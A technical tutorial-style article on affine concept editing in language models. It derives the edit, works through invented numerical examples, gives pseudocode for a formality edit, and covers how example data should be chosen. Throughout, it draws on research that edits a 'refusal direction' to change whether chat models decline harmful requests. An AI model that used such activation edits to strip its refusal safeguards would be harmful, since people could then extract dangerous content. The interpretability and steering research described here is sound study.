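# Affine Concept Editing: Fitting It from Examples and How Reliable It Is Compared with Adding a Steering Vector

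## Concept directions and the three ways of editing them

Affine concept editing (ACE) changes how strongly a language model expresses a concept, such as formality or cheerfulness, by altering the model's internal state, the numbers it computes while producing text. It requires no retraining and no change to the prompt. *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, November 2024) proposed ACE, which combines two existing techniques. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a fixed vector to the internal state. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) used directional ablation, which deletes one component of that state.

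"Refusal" in these titles means a chat model declining a request. Most published tests of ACE are on refusal, though the method's arithmetic is not specific to it. A search for "ACE" also turns up papers on several unrelated methods with the same abbreviation.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), Braun gives the example of "cat", which might become token number 1777 and then a vector starting with 0.41. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers, which mix in information from the surrounding text, and turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

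An activation is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. Within a model, it has the same number of entries at every layer, which is 1,600 in GPT-2-XL, a fairly small model from 2019, and up to tens of thousands in large models.

Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, a channel that does no processing of its own. A layer's output stays in the stream until another layer removes it, so a change made at a middle layer reaches every later layer.

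Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no privileged set of axes. If you rotate the whole space and rotate the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, you get exactly the same model. So there is no particular reason for any single number in an activation to mean anything by itself, and it makes more sense to look for meaning in directions, which usually involve many numbers at once.

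To change an activation while the model runs, a program stops the computation at some layer, calculates a new vector from the old one, and lets the remaining layers continue from there. The model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) don't change, so switching the edit off restores the original behaviour. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues named this practice activation engineering in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). In their simplest demonstration, they ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the difference while the model continued some other text. The continuations became more affectionate. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of completions were about weddings, compared with about 2% without it.

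### Concepts as directions

For a subtraction like that to work, "more loving" has to correspond to roughly the same direction whatever the text is about. Under the linear representation hypothesis, which generalizes this idea, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and how far an activation extends in that direction gives the concept's strength. The hypothesis goes back to work on word vectors, where researchers noticed that the step from "king" to "queen" is close to the step from "man" to "woman".

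*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has known counterexamples: some models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and numbers in addition problems as points on a spiral. The weak form is hard to test, because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as one the hypothesis never covered. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to specify the model, the place inside it, the feature and the data.

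Their survey includes an example of why the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained linear classifiers to read the state of the board from a model that had learned the game Othello. The classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at telling black stones from white, but 99% accurate at telling "my" stones from "your" stones. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms that people had not first thought to look for.

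Being able to read a concept from a model's activations also doesn't prove that the model uses it. Testing that requires changing the activations. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues did this for sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). When they removed the sentiment direction from a model's activations, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. When they added increasingly negative multiples of the direction, the model's continuations of a glowing review became more negative and stayed mostly coherent. The only part of the hypothesis ACE needs is that a single concept in a single model has a direction with some causal effect on the model's output.

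Projection measures how far an activation extends in a direction. If the activation is drawn as an arrow and the direction as a line, the component along that direction is the length of the shadow the arrow casts on the line when light falls at right angles to the line. In an invented model whose activations have two numbers instead of thousands, the direction for formality might be (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. For the activation (10, 5), the component is the sum of the products of matching entries, 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10. The activation then splits into a part along the direction, 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8), and a remainder at right angles to it, (4, −3), which holds everything else the activation encodes.

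Researchers usually find a concept direction by collecting two sets of examples, one that shows the concept and one that does not. They run the model on both sets and record the activations at a chosen layer and token. The concept direction is the difference in means, r = r+ − r−, where r+ is the average activation over the first set and r− is the average over the second. Tigges and colleagues, for example, used template film reviews with a slot for a positive or negative adjective. Features that occur equally in both sets cancel in the subtraction, but any systematic difference between the sets remains, even if it is not the concept the researcher had in mind.

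Suppose that in the invented model casual texts average (7, 6) and formal texts average (10, 10). Then r is (3, 4), which has length 5 and points in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Arditi and colleagues note that the direction of such a vector is the one along which the two averages differ, and its length is how far apart they are. The casual average has a component of 9 along r, and the formal average has a component of 14.

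### The three edits

All three edits leave the part of the activation perpendicular to r unchanged. They differ only in how they change the component along r, which is a single number.

Vector addition increases or decreases that number by a fixed amount. The researcher multiplies the direction by a chosen number and adds the result to every activation at the chosen positions. In CAA, the vector is the difference in means over many contrasting pairs of prompts. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every token after the user's prompt. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues reviewed more than 130 papers in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) and describe vector addition as the most popular way of steering activations.

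Directional ablation sets each activation's component along r to zero by subtracting it, so the amount removed varies from token to token. Arditi and colleagues do this at every layer and token position, which stops the model from representing anything in that direction.

ACE sets the activation's component along r to a chosen level. It first removes the existing component, as ablation does, then adds the component of r− (the offset) and a multiple of r. The steering parameter, alpha, is that multiple. An alpha of 0 puts the component at the average of the examples without the concept, 1 puts it at the average of the examples with it, and 0.5 puts it halfway between them.

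The table shows the result of each edit on two activations of the invented model. The first is the activation above, which has a component of 10. The second comes from a somewhat more formal text and has a component of 13.

| Edit | Component of 10 becomes | Component of 13 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Vector addition, adding r once | 15 | 18 |
| Directional ablation | 0 | 0 |
| ACE, alpha = 0 | 9 | 9 |
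| ACE, alpha = 1 | 14 | 14 |

### Where zero is

The method is called "affine" because of a distinction that people often blur when they talk about "linear" representations. A strictly linear function has no constant term, so an input of zero gives an output of zero, as in converting inches to centimetres. An affine function may add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which means multiplying by 1.8 and then adding 32. Zero on the Celsius scale is a reference point and does not mean that there is no heat.

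Marshall and colleagues argue that people who treat a concept as a direction have usually assumed, without saying why, that the concept is absent when the activation is all zeros. They doubt this because most behaviours in a network are typically present to some degree, and because typical activations often lie far from the origin.

The invented model shows the problem with measuring from the origin. Measured from there in units of r, the casual average scores 1.8 and the formal average 2.8. A score of 0 is further below the casual average than the casual average is below the formal one, so it doesn't represent casual writing, and perhaps no text the model has processed would produce an activation there. Measured from r−, the casual average scores 0 and the formal average 1. The activation (10, 5) scores 0.2, which is sensible for a slightly formal sentence.

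The objection to using the origin as a baseline affects the three edits differently. It doesn't apply to vector addition, which adds a fixed amount whatever the current level is, though that method has another drawback, discussed below. It applies fully to directional ablation, which sets the component along r to zero. If r− has almost no component along r, the origin is a good baseline, and ablation does nearly the same thing as ACE at alpha = 0. If that component is large, ablation moves every activation far from the values the model normally works with, and Marshall and colleagues report that it made one model produce nonsense. Arditi and colleagues' approach, as Marshall and colleagues describe it, adds r back after ablating, so it has the same problem.

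Baselines other than zero were in use before ACE. To measure what part of a model contributes, researchers have long replaced its output with either zeros or its average over a dataset, and Tigges and colleagues describe both methods. ACE at alpha = 0 resembles replacement with the average, but it changes only one direction and averages only over examples that lack the concept. *COSMIC* (2025), a later paper on finding refusal directions, similarly presents ACE as a generalization of ablation and addition with a baseline term.

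Lee and colleagues list Marshall and colleagues among the works that discuss the hypothesis's limitations, yet their own proposed definition of a linear representation allows a constant term. Under that definition, the criticism does not refute the hypothesis, but it does mean that zero should not be read as the absence of a concept. *IDEEA* (2026), a steering method that picks a different direction for each input, still treats the origin of activation space as "no meaning".

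### Pushing a behaviour and setting its level

Vector addition shifts every activation by the same amount, regardless of how much of the concept is already there. In the table, two activations that began 3 apart are still 3 apart after the shift. If a company wants its replies to customers to be equally formal, whether the customer writes in slang or like a solicitor, adding the same vector each time makes all the replies more formal but may leave them about as uneven as before. A vector large enough for the slangiest exchange could be far too large for the solicitor's.

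The company wants a given alpha to produce the same degree of the behaviour whatever the prompt, a property Marshall and colleagues call standardization. They also require that an alpha of 1 should produce the behaviour and an alpha of 0 should prevent it. They do not claim that everyone needs this. Someone who only wants to bias a model may be better off adding a steering vector. For example, an assistant that should be a little warmer in general should presumably still write differently about a bereavement than about a birthday, and an edit that set warmth to one level would make both equally warm.

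Setting the component also does not guarantee the behaviour. ACE makes the component along r equal across prompts at the point where it intervenes. If the model also encodes part of the concept in directions orthogonal to r, that part still varies with the prompt, and later layers can still use it. One therefore has to measure whether equal components produce equal behaviour.

A middle course is to hold an activation at a level only when it would otherwise fall below it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), wanted to stop chat models from drifting out of their usual helpful character over long or emotional conversations. They found a direction that separates the default assistant from other characters a model can play, and set a minimum for the component along it, a technique they call activation capping. Capping leaves activations already above the minimum unchanged,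 whereas a constant push towards the assistant would have moved every activation, including those that had not drifted. They measured activations and set the minimum at about the default assistant's typical value, so here too the reference point is an observed level and not the origin. On prompts designed to talk a model into a harmful persona, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance across four tests of general ability. This is evidence that holding a level is useful, though capping is a different edit from ACE.

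## The affine edit derived and worked through

The formula for ACE follows from requiring alpha to be 0 at the average level of the examples without the concept and 1 at the average level of those with it. Marshall and colleagues derive the formula by splitting an activation into parts parallel and perpendicular to r, then moving the point from which they measure the parallel part.

### From a linear to an affine decomposition

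The parallel part of an activation v is its projection onto r:

proj_r(v) = (r·v / |r|²) r

Here r·v is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and |r|² is the squared length of r. The number in brackets is the component of v along r, in units of r's length. Adding alpha to that number gives v + alpha r, which is vector addition. Setting it to zero gives v − proj_r(v), which is directional ablation. Setting it to alpha gives v − proj_r(v) + alpha r.

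That last edit sets a level, as ACE does, but it counts the level from the origin. To count from somewhere else, choose a reference point v0 and split the displacement v − v0 into parallel and perpendicular parts. The level of v along r is now

a(v) = r·(v − v0) / |r|²

which is zero at v0 and, in general, not zero at the origin. It is an affine function of v, because multiplying out the bracket leaves a constant, −r·v0/|r|². Changing the level to alpha and leaving the perpendicular part alone gives

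v′ = v − proj_r(v) + proj_r(v0) + alpha r

The perpendicular part of v0 cancels out, so choosing a reference point in a space of thousands of dimensions only requires choosing one number, the position along r that counts as zero.

### Fixing r and the offset

Nothing so far determines r or v0. Marshall and colleagues require the edit's average output over activations to be r− at alpha = 0 and r+ at alpha = 1.

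For any activation, the results of the edit at alpha = 1 and at alpha = 0 differ by exactly r, so their averages also differ by r. The conditions require those averages to differ by r+ − r−, so r = r+ − r−. (Marshall and colleagues assume that r points along the difference in means and solve for its length, but the full conditions determine both its direction and its length.) *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical treatment of steering, mentions scaling the steering vector to length 1 as an optional step. With ACE, that would break the second condition, because alpha = 1 would move an activation one unit of length above the r− level instead of the full distance between the class means.

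The first condition fixes the offset. Since v − proj_r(v) has nothing along r, the edited activation at alpha = 0 has exactly proj_r(v0) along r, whatever v was. That has to match the parallel part of r−, so proj_r(v0) = proj_r(r−). The obvious choice is v0 = r−, although any other point at the same level along r would give an identical edit. The result is

v′ = v − proj_r(v) + proj_r(r−) + alpha r

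The conditions also apply to the part perpendicular to r, which the edit doesn't change. For the example activations, this part meets the conditions because r+ and r− differ only by r and so have the same perpendicular part. Any mixture of the two example sets also has that perpendicular part on average. For inputs unlike the examples, only the component along r is guaranteed to match the class mean.

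Written with a matrix, the edit is

v′ = (I − r rᵀ/|r|²) v + (r·r−/|r|² + alpha) r

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, and r rᵀ is the square table of products of every entry of r with every other. The first term strips out the component along r. The second is a constant vector, the same for every activation at a given alpha.

This form is useful because, as Gaintseva and colleagues point out, an affine edit can be built into a model's weights, where it adds no computation at run time. That works for the output of a single weight matrix, such as an attention layer's. The residual stream is a running sum of many such outputs, so a hook is easier to use there. A hook is a small function that the program calls whenever a chosen layer finishes.

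A hook has no need of the matrix, which for activations of 8,000 numbers would have 64 million entries. Taking v0 = r− and collecting terms gives

v′ = v + (alpha − a(v)) r

So ACE is vector addition with a coefficient computed for each activation, equal to the target level minus the current level. Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, use a rule of the same form to make a text-to-speech model talk faster or slower. The correction is large when the activation is far from the target, zero when it is at the target, and reversed when it is past it.

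They set the zero point of their scale at the average over speech at its original tempo, which was not midway between the slow and fast averages. They note that a different zero point would only shift the scale by a constant. Measuring from the origin instead shifts the scale by an amount that depends on the model.

### A worked example

Another invented model has two numbers per activation. Casual texts average r− = (3, 4) and formal texts average r+ = (5, 4). Their difference is r = r+ − r− = (2, 0), so |r|² = 4 and r·r−/|r|² = 6/4 = 1.5. The matrix replaces the first number with 0 and keeps the second. The constant vector is 1.5r plus alpha times r, which is (3, 0) plus alpha times (2, 0).

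The activations to edit are (4.6, 7), from a fairly formal text, and (3.2, 2), from a text barely more formal than the casual average. The last column of the table gives each result's level on the scale where r− is 0 and r+ is 1.

| Edit | Formula | (4.6, 7) becomes | (3.2, 2) becomes | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | v | (4.6, 7) | (3.2, 2) | 0.8 and 0.1 |
| Vector addition, alpha = 1 | v + r | (6.6, 7) | (5.2, 2) | 1.8 and 1.1 |
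| Directional ablation | v − proj_r(v) | (0, 7) | (0, 2) | −1.5 and −1.5 |
| Ablation, then adding r | v − proj_r(v) + r | (2, 7) | (2, 2) | −0.5 and −0.5 |
| ACE, alpha = 0 | v − proj_r(v) + proj_r(r−) | (3, 7) | (3, 2) | 0 and 0 |
| ACE, alpha = 1 | v − proj_r(v) + proj_r(r−) + r | (5, 7) | (5, 2) | 1 and 1 |

The older methods each use only some of ACE's terms. Vector addition has only the alpha r term, and directional ablation has only the subtraction. Ablation followed by adding r has both but lacks the offset.

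Vector addition takes both activations past the formal average, one of them by 0.8 of a class gap. An activation that started at r− would have landed exactly on that average. Braun accordingly describes CAA as shifting the activations of examples without the concept until their average matches the average of those with it. *Representation Surgery* (2024) proves the stronger result that, if you know which inputs lack the concept and edit only those, adding the difference in means is the affine edit that matches the averages with the least squared change to the activations. ACE is for the more common case in which nobody has labelled the incoming prompts.

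Ablation leaves both activations 1.5 class gaps below the casual average, where natural text may never put them. Adding r afterwards still leaves them half a gap below that average, even though the edit is meant to make the model formal. It is unclear whether the model would write formally from there.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studies the effect of ablating single neurons in four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judge statements true or false. It measures every intervention from the midpoint between a neuron's values on a true statement and on its false counterpart. Setting a neuron to zero is neutral only if that midpoint is zero, which it rarely is for neurons specialized for a task.

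In the invented model, the midpoint is 4 and each class average is 1 away from it, so ablation puts the activation four times as far from the midpoint as the casual average is. Ahmad and colleagues found that later parts of the model responded roughly in proportion to the change when they kept a neuron between its natural values for the two classes. When they pushed it beyond its value for the opposite class, the response levelled off. The effect of an edit far outside that range is therefore hard to predict from the effects of edits inside it.

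The origin is the right place when activations average zero and have equal, uncorrelated variation in every direction. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that ablation then removes a concept's linear trace while disturbing the activations as little as any affine map can. If the two classes are also equally common, the midpoint between their means is the origin, so ablation does the same thing as ACE at alpha = 0.5.

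In the example, r lies along the first axis, so the edit looks like overwriting one number. Directions in real models don't line up with an axis. For the earlier invented model, with r = (3, 4), r− = (7, 6) and v = (10, 5), the matrix has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). Multiplying v by this matrix gives (4, −3), the remainder found before. The constant at alpha = 1 is (1.8 + 1) × (3, 4) = (8.4, 11.2), so v′ = (12.4, 8.2). Both numbers have changed, and the component along r is now 14, the same as for the formal average.

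### What the arithmetic guarantees

After the edit, every activation has the same component along r. The dot product of r with v′ is r·r− + alpha |r|², which does not depend on v, so no later step can recover the original level from that direction. If the model also used the direction for something other than the concept, the edit erases that information too.

Repeating the edit changes nothing, because the level is already at alpha and the second pass adds zero. Applying it with one alpha and then another gives the same result as applying only the second. If a programmer attaches the hook twice by mistake, ACE's output is unchanged, whereas vector addition would add the steering vector twice. This holds only when the edit is repeated at the same point in the model, because the class means, and therefore the edit, differ between layers.

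The derivation does not guarantee how the model will respond to inputs unlike the examples. Suppose the researcher fitted the edit on business letters, with r− at (3, 4), and then runs the model on computer code, whose activations average (4, 9). ACE at alpha = 0 moves that average to (3, 9). The first number now matches r−, but the second keeps its value for code, so the model receives a combination that neither example set contained.

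Marshall and colleagues edit every token at the output of a single layer, so no information bypasses the edit, and later layers can recover the concept only from the perpendicular part.

In the example sets, the edit leaves nothing that a linear readout could use to tell the two classes apart. Both classes have the same average after the edit, and by a theorem that Gaintseva and colleagues restate, a linear predictor can then do no better than a constant guess. This is true at any alpha, because alpha only sets the level that both classes share. LEACE, which removes all linearly readable information with the least change to the activations, rests on the same theorem.

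But a model's layers are not linear. Suppose the second number stays close to 4 in formal texts but ranges from 1 to 7 in casual ones. Both groups average 4, but a nonlinear layer could still learn to separate them. New inputs may also carry linear traces of the concept that the examples did not have.

Models seem to carry the same information along several routes. Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons per model that mattered most for the true-or-false verdict. When they set those neurons to the values for the opposite verdict, between 43% and 47% of the margin between the right and wrong answers remained. They also derive that when an edit sets a direction to the same value for every input, as ACE does, later parts of the model get the same signal from that direction for both classes, so any class information they still have arrives by other routes.

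Later layers can also reduce an edit's effect. Of 81 directions downstream of the main neurons, 52 opposed those neurons' signal in the unedited model. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, so the verdict changes less than expected. These percentages may not carry over to ACE, because they come from a single task and a neuron is a narrower target than a difference in means. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) describes a related correction mechanism that operates several times on nearly every token, even without an intervention.

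Sometimes the recovery is visible in the text. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models off their assigned task. In 3.8% of cases the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject while the steering was still on. I would expect fewer such interruptions with formality, because a change of tone is harder to notice than a push off topic. Still, the result shows that a model's behaviour can change while the intervention stays constant.

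Equal components can also become unequal at the next step. Most current models, including the four that Ahmad and colleagues studied, rescale an activation to a standard size before a layer processes it. The edited activations (5, 7) and (5, 2) have lengths of about 8.6 and 5.4. Rescaling both to length 1 changes their components along r to 0.58 and 0.93. The lengths probably differ much less when activations have thousands of numbers, but ACE guarantees equal components only in the residual stream, not in the rescaled input to the next layer.

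### Standardization

Marshall and colleagues define standardization by behaviour and not by components. Write B(x, alpha) for the degree of the behaviour that a model shows on prompt x at a given alpha, such as the probability of a refusal or an average formality rating. A steering method is standardized if

- for each alpha, B(x, alpha) is the same for every prompt x, and
- alpha = 1 produces the behaviour and alpha = 0 produces its absence, which they call the null-behaviour.

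On a graph of behaviour against alpha, the curves for different kinds of prompt would coincide. Either of two opposites can count as the behaviour, so one could just as well fit the edit for casualness and swap the roles of 0 and 1.

The definition does not specify how behaviour varies with alpha. An alpha of 0.5 puts the component halfway between the class means, but the writing may not be halfway between informal and formal. A higher alpha also doesn't always strengthen the behaviour. *COSMIC* reports ACE at settings of 1, 2 and 3 on five chat models that seldom refused anything, and in none of them did refusals rise steadily with alpha. One model refused fewer harmful requests at settings of 2 and 3 than it did without steering. These two settings lie beyond r+, where the examples give little guidance.

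An alpha of 0 means something different in each method. In vector addition it means no intervention, so a prompt that already brings out the behaviour still does, and the method fails the second requirement. Directional ablation has no alpha, but in the version that adds r back, an alpha of 0 leaves the component at the origin, and how much of the behaviour results depends on where the origin lies relative to the class means. In ACE, an alpha of 0 sets the component to the r− level, which is an active edit that will make a formal letter casual. The only way to switch ACE off is to skip it.

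Standardization is the wrong aim for users who only want to bias a model, and for some others too. ACE sets the same level at every token, so it evens out variation within a text as well as between texts. That would not suit a novelist who wants a formal narrator and slangy characters. Editing the prompt's tokens can also remove information about how the user wrote, which is a problem if the task is to judge whether a letter is too formal. Editing only the tokens the model generates avoids some of this, but it lets the prompt's original level affect the output through the model's attention to earlier tokens.

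Often only activations on one side of a boundary need correcting. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests a method that leaves an activation alone if it is already on the wanted side and otherwise moves it to a target level. With the boundary at the midpoint of the example, 4, and the target at the formal average, (3.2, 2) would become (5, 2) and (4.6, 7) would stay unchanged. Activation capping, which only raises activations that fall below a minimum, is similar. Both methods keep some of the natural variation that ACE removes, and either is probably a better choice for an assistant that only has to avoid sounding too casual.

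### Pseudocode for a formality edit

Formality is a reasonable concept to practise on, because there is independent evidence that models have a steerable representation of it. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) compared sentences that use the same word literally and as slang, such as "fire" for a blaze and for an excellent film. They found internal features of Gemma-2-9B-IT that respond to slang in English, Hebrew and Russian. Steering with those features changed how formal the model's output was in those languages and in six others that were not used to find the features.

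They did not use a difference in means, though. The signal for informality was also spread over many features, most of them specific to one or two languages, so a single direction fitted on English may capture only part of that signal.

The pseudocode follows Marshall and colleagues. It reads activations at the output of layer L, usually near the middle of the model, at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. It edits the activations of every token at the output of the same layer. Each pair of prompts contains the same request, once for a formal reply and once for a casual one.

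```
# Fit once
for each (formal_prompt, casual_prompt) in example_pairs:
    add activation(formal_prompt, layer L, last token) to formal
    add activation(casual_prompt, layer L, last token) to casual

r_plus  = mean(formal)
r_minus = mean(casual)
r       = r_plus - r_minus

# Edit one activation
function ace(v, alpha):
    level = dot(r, v - r_minus) / dot(r, r)
    return v + (alpha - level) * r

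# Use while the model runs
each time layer L produces its output:
    replace every token's activation v with ace(v, alpha)
```

Verdini and colleagues' hook differs in that it edits only the token the model is currently generating, leaving the prompt's activations unchanged.

A few checks catch most mistakes before the model generates any text. Up to rounding error, `ace(r_minus, 1)` should return `r_plus`, `ace(r_plus, 0)` should return `r_minus`, and applying `ace` twice with the same alpha should give the same result as applying it once. With r_minus = (7, 6) and r_plus = (10, 10), `ace((10, 5), 1)` should return (12.4, 8.2). If it returns (10.48, 5.64), the code has scaled r to length 1 but still measures the level in class gaps.

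## What the example sets must contain

The prompts in both example sets must be in the format the model will see in use, including the chat template (the fixed markers that a chat model expects around a user's message). Their activations must come from the layer where the edit will run. This layer is easy to get wrong because Marshall and colleagues edit a layer's output, while the experiments in *COSMIC* edit a layer's input, so the same point in the model is layer 14 in the first paper and layer 15 in the second.

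Vector addition tolerates some mistakes here, because it uses only the difference between the two averages. ACE also uses r− itself, in the offset.

### An error that cancels in r but not in r−

In the invented model from the last worked example, casual texts average (3, 4), formal texts average (5, 4), and r is (2, 0). Suppose the researcher forgets to apply the chat template when collecting examples, which adds (1, 2) to every activation. The table shows what happens to the activation (3.2, 2) when the model later runs with the template.

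| | Fitted with the template | Fitted without it |
|---|---|---|
| r− | (3, 4) | (4, 6) |
| r+ | (5, 4) | (6, 6) |
| r | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Vector addition, alpha = 1 | (5.2, 2) | (5.2, 2) |
| ACE, alpha = 0 | (3, 2) | (4, 2) |
| ACE, alpha = 1 | (5, 2) | (6, 2) |

Vector addition gives the same result with or without the shift. With ACE, alpha = 0 now puts the activation halfway between the casual and formal averages, and alpha = 1 puts it half a class gap above the formal average. In general, a shift s common to both sets moves every ACE result by r·s/|r|² class gaps. Only the part of s along r matters, so the 2 in the second coordinate has no effect.

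The code checks at the end of the previous section would not catch this, because they compare the function with the averages r− and r+, which it matches exactly. But those averages are wrong for the prompts the model will receive.

### What alpha = 0 should mean

The texts in the set without the concept can either show its opposite or be neutral. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) uses both. To steer towards one end of a scale, such as positive sentiment, it subtracts the average for the other end. To steer towards a subject as a whole, such as political content of any leaning, it averages over both ends and subtracts the average over neutral sentences.

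For ACE, the choice of texts for r− also sets the meaning of alpha. Suppose neutral texts average (4, 4) in the invented model. If r− comes from casual texts, alpha = 0 makes the model write casually. If r− comes from neutral texts, alpha = 0 makes it write neutrally, and alpha = −1 gives the casual average. A company that wants zero to mean "no particular tone" should collect neutral replies, even though slangy ones would give a stronger contrast.

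### Matched pairs and separate collections

In matched pairs, each example appears twice with only the concept changed. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses a language model to list 100 subjects per concept and puts each into a template twice, which gives pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". When a concept has no obvious opposite, the researcher has to construct the match. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) steers between the words "bank" and "treasury" using two lists of clues. Both lists contain clues that fit either word, such as "money" and "finance", and each adds clues that fit only its own word, such as "teller" for "bank" and "bonds" for "treasury".

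The alternative is to use two unmatched collections, such as solicitors' letters and text messages. These are easier to find, but they differ in many ways besides formality.

Pairing helps because it guarantees that both sets cover the same subjects in the same proportions. How one pairs the activations does not affect the vector, as Braun notes, because the average of the paired differences equals the difference of the two averages. Two unpaired sets with the same balance of subjects would also work, though r would be noisier.

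Good pairs can still give ACE a bad r−. Sentences like "a chef is sad" are all very short statements about people with jobs. Whatever they have in common cancels in r but stays in r−, just as the missing template did. For ACE, the examples should therefore resemble both each other and the text the model will process. The formula also allows r to come from the pairs and the offset from a separate batch of concept-free text in the real format, though one would have to measure whether this improves the edit in practice.

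### How a difference in topic enters the direction

Suppose the second number in the invented model tracks legal vocabulary, and the researcher takes most of the formal examples from solicitors' letters. The formal average is now (5, 6) instead of (5, 4), so r is (2, 2), which points as much toward legal vocabulary as toward formality.

Suppose two texts are exactly as casual as the casual average, but one has little legal vocabulary, at (3, 2), and the other has a lot, at (3, 6). Vector addition moves them to (5, 4) and (5, 8), which gives both the formality of the formal average but too much legal vocabulary. ACE at alpha = 1 moves them to (6, 5) and (4, 7). It measures the current level along r, so it counts missing legal vocabulary as informality and moves the first text too far. It counts the second text as already half formal and moves it too little. A contaminated direction thus affects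 both what ACE adds and how much it adds. In this example, equally casual texts end up unequally formal, which is the problem ACE was meant to solve.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much such a difference harms vector addition. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the instructions into five topics. They built two data sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They computed the steering direction by subtracting the average over all classes from the average of the target class.

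With the skewed data, the direction had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the planted topic, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The steering score, which combines concept strength, fluency and instruction following, fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale up to 2. Subtracting the topic's component from the direction raised the score to 0.583, so the topic accounts for essentially all of the loss.

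The same repair works for ACE if the topic direction is known. If u is the unit vector in that direction, the repair replaces r with r′ = r − (u·r)u. Since r′·r = |r′|², the average r+ is still at level 1 and r− is still at level 0, so alpha keeps its meaning. In the example, u is (0, 1), and the repair turns (2, 2) back into (2, 0). When the topics are unlabelled, Xenos and colleagues propose keeping only directions in which the target class varies more than other classes do. This method scored 0.543 on the skewed data.

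Writing style, formatting and length can enter the direction in the same way. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports an example from steering LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which generates text by gradual refinement instead of word by word. In one attempt to make film reviews more formal, the model kept repeating the phrase "president of the Senate" because the chosen features responded to the vocabulary of a particular subject, not to formality in general. The fix was to label 20,000 film reviews with a formality classifier, so that the formal and casual examples came from the same kind of text.

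In tasks with fixed answers, the contamination can come from the answer labels. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers vectors built from a model's successes and failures. If most of the failures are on items that share the same correct answer, the vector largely captures a preference for the other answer. The paper's suggested remedies include balancing the answers within each set and swapping the labels.

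### The data in published work

Marshall and colleagues took their examples of refusal from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and their examples without refusal from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They read each activation at the last token of the prompt, which belongs to the chat template.

*COSMIC* follows the same plan with 180 training prompts per class, and considers the last five tokens of the template as positions to read from. These tokens are the same in every prompt, which should reduce how much of a request's wording gets into the averages. The averages still reflect the difference in subject, because the model has processed the whole request by that point. In these data, the harmful requests are also the ones the model refuses, so r mixes harmfulness with refusal.

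CAA uses multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A and B. Each question appears once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other letter. Panickssery and colleagues point out that the two prompts therefore differ by a single token. In an example from Braun's thesis, the question is "Are you feeling happy today?" and the answers are "Yes" and "No". CAA takes the activation at the position of the answer letter. If A always marked the happy answer, the vector would partly encode the letter A, so *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) randomizes which letter marks which answer.

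Multiple-choice pairs control content tightly, but they suit CAA better than ACE. With these pairs, r− is the average activation at an answer letter, a position that never occurs in an ordinary conversation.

These habits also complicate comparisons between methods. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of five steering methods, fits ACE on ordinary prompts and edits every token, but fits CAA on multiple-choice pairs and edits only the tokens after the instruction. A difference between their scores could come from the data or the token positions as well as from the form of the edit.

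### Reading one token and editing all of them

Editing every token with a direction taken from one token assumes that the concept has the same direction at every position. ACE also assumes that the level that means the concept is absent is the same at every position.

Suppose the first number averages 3 at the last prompt token of casual text, as before, but 2 at ordinary words in that text. At alpha = 0, ACE raises the average at those words to 3, which moves them toward formal by half the gap between the classes, even though the text was already casual. Positions could easily differ this much, since the last token of a template has a special role that most words don't have.

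One alternative is to average activations over all the tokens of each example, as Xenos and colleagues do when computing their directions. This better suits an edit applied at every token, but the averages reflect more of the examples' wording, so the sets must be more closely matched. Another option is to read activations at the tokens the model generates and edit only at those tokens.

### When the two sets stop differing in behaviour

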